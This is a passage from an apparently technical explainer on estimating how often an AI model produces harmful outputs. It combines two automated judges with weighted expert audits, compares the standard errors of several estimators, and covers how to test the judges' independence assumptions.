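A developer who wants a range instead of a curve needs outside evidence for a limit on the dependence. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate is 52.5% and the estimate under independence is 50.2%. The range is 41.3–59.7% with a limit that matches the simulated dependence, and 45.7–54.7% with a limit half as large.

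### Adding 100 expert labels

An audited estimate starts with a prediction for every output and corrects it using the outputs that experts have labelled. Let φ be the probability that an output is chosen for labelling, which the developer sets in advance. Then

audited harm rate = average of [prediction + (label − prediction) / φ],

where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the second term is zero for outputs without a label. An output with a 1-in-16 chance of selection counts 16 times if chosen. On average over the random draw, the predictions cancel and only the labels remain, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. Good predictions only reduce its random error.

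For model A, the latent class model gives an output an 86% probability of being harmful if both judges flagged it, about 8% if only one did and 0.1% if neither did. The expected numbers of harmful outputs in these three groups are therefore about 12, 7 and 1, a total of 20. Suppose the developer sends experts all 14 outputs that both judges flagged, a random third of the 91 that one judge flagged and a random sixteenth of the 895 that neither flagged, about 100 outputs in all.

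| Outputs | Labelled | Predicted harmful among these | Found harmful | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged | 14 | 12.05 | 12 | 1 | −0.1 |
| One judge flagged | 30 | 2.29 | 2 | 3 | −0.9 |
| Neither flagged | 56 | 0.06 | 0 | 16 | −1.0 |

The corrections reduce the total from 20 to 18, a harm rate of 1.8%. If the experts had found one harmful output among the 56 that neither judge flagged, the total would have been 34 and the estimate 3.4%. The experts are unlikely to find one if the judges err independently, but the audit has no other way to detect harm that both judges missed.

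Without the weights, 14 harmful outputs among 100 labeled ones would look like a harm rate of 14%. Ameur and colleagues also require that no output's label influence its prediction. The latent class predictions meet this condition because the model uses no labels.

### Which audited estimate to use

How judges are combined with labels matters a great deal when harm is rare. Chen and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen correction, using error rates measured on the labelled outputs, with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's flag rate and subtracts its average overcount on the labelled outputs. They prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. A tuned version, which weights the judge according to its accuracy, does better still. For yes-or-no labels, it achieves the smallest variance possible with one judge's verdicts and randomly chosen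 labels.

Their formulas and Ameur and colleagues' give these standard errors for model A's harm rate, with 1,000 outputs and about 100 labels.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, judge 1, random labels | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, judge 1, random labels | 2.4 points |
| Random labels alone, no judge | 1.4 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, judge 1, random labels | 1.3 points |
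| Predictions from both judges, random labels | 1.0 points |
| Predictions from both judges, labels concentrated on flagged outputs | 0.7 points |
| Two judges, no labels, if all the assumptions hold | 0.7 points |

The figures are rough because 100 random labels would include only about two harmful outputs. Still, the first two methods are worse than ignoring the judge, because the Rogan-Gladen correction estimates judge 1's sensitivity from about two cases and the untuned method adds the noise from all of the judge's false alarms.

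The unlabelled design is as precise as the best audit in the table, but its standard error does not include any bias from failed assumptions. For model B, its standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 2.4 for an audit of 100 random outputs with both judges' predictions.

Ameur and colleagues' three-judge simulation shows the same trade-off. The estimate without labels was as accurate as a 10% audit when the judges erred independently. As the judges' errors became more dependent, the estimate's error rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343, while the audit's stayed between 0.0062 and 0.0096.

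Concentrating the labels reduced the variance much less in their work than it does for model A. Random labelling had a variance only 7.7% above the ideal allocation's. A two-stage audit, which used the first labels to decide how to allocate the rest, had a variance within 1.8% of the ideal, but only with 500,000 runs. In the table above, concentrating the labels roughly halves the variance, because most of model A's harmful outputs are among the 105 that at least one judge flagged.

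The developer should fix the number of labels in advance. Experts usually deliver labels in batches, and stopping as soon as the interval looks decisive makes the interval less reliable. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every run contained the true rate at every recalculation in only 53.5% of cases. An interval designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5% of cases, but it was wider.

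### What the labels reveal about the assumptions

The same audit is also the easiest way available to test whether the judges' false alarms are independent. In the last section, a correlation of 0.3 between them doubled the number of model A's outputs that both judges flagged to about 28, and the latent class model counted nearly all of these as harmful. Experts would find only about 13 of them harmful, so having experts label those 28 outputs would expose the problem.

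Shared misses are harder to find. With a correlation of 0.3, both judges would miss about two of model A's harmful outputs instead of one, among nearly 900 outputs that neither judge flagged. For model B, both would miss about 20 instead of 10, among some 750. Even labeling 100 of model B's unflagged outputs would turn up about three harmful ones instead of one or two, a difference too small to prove much.

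Checking the constant-accuracy assumption also takes many labels when harm is rare. With 100 random labels from each model, the difference between judge 1's two measured false-positive rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the audit would often miss a rise from 5% to 10%. Estimating judge 1's sensitivity on model A to within 20 points either way takes about 15 harmful outputs, or about 770 random labels. But the audited estimate does not depend on either assumption, so an audit too small to test them can still correct the estimate when they fail.

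The audited rate depends on the experts' accuracy. If they wrongly called 1% of harmless outputs harmful, model A's audited rate would be about 3.0% instead of 2.0%. A second expert should check any output that the first expert marks as harmful but neither judge flagged, because these outputs carry the largest weight.

The number of labels needed depends on the number of outputs and how rare harm is. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated studies of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, with five imperfect tests and a perfect test for some of the subjects. At a true prevalence of 8%, with 250 people and correlated errors, the prevalence estimated without any true labels could range from 12% to 38%. The three models they fitted could give similar estimates that were all wrong.

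True labels for a random 20% of people greatly improved the estimates and mattered more than choosing the right model of the correlation. The researchers recommend labeling at least 20% in studies of about 250 people and would prefer 50%. Labels mattered less with 1,000 people and a prevalence of 40%. A developer studying a safe model, by contrast, has few harmful outputs and so has the most to gain from labels.

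### When to rely on the judges alone

Sometimes no suitable expert is available. Few people can tell whether instructions for making a dangerous pathogen would work, and those who can may not have time to read 100 answers. In that case, the two-judge estimate with its sensitivity curve is better than a raw flag rate, but the developer should present it as a range that depends on the assumed correlation.

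In other cases, the labels cost too much to repeat. A developer that tests a new version of a model every week might audit one version in ten and use the two judges to watch for changes in between. Each audit shows how far off the estimate without labels was for that version, but later versions may make different kinds of mistakes, so a large change in the estimate is a reason to audit again early.

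The design is most useful as a screen before an audit. If the developer's limit is a harm rate of 10%, model B's estimate exceeds it at every correlation in the sensitivity curve, so the labels are better used on model A. The developer can also use the predictions from the two judges to choose which of model A's outputs to send to the experts, which is how 100 labels gave a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.4.
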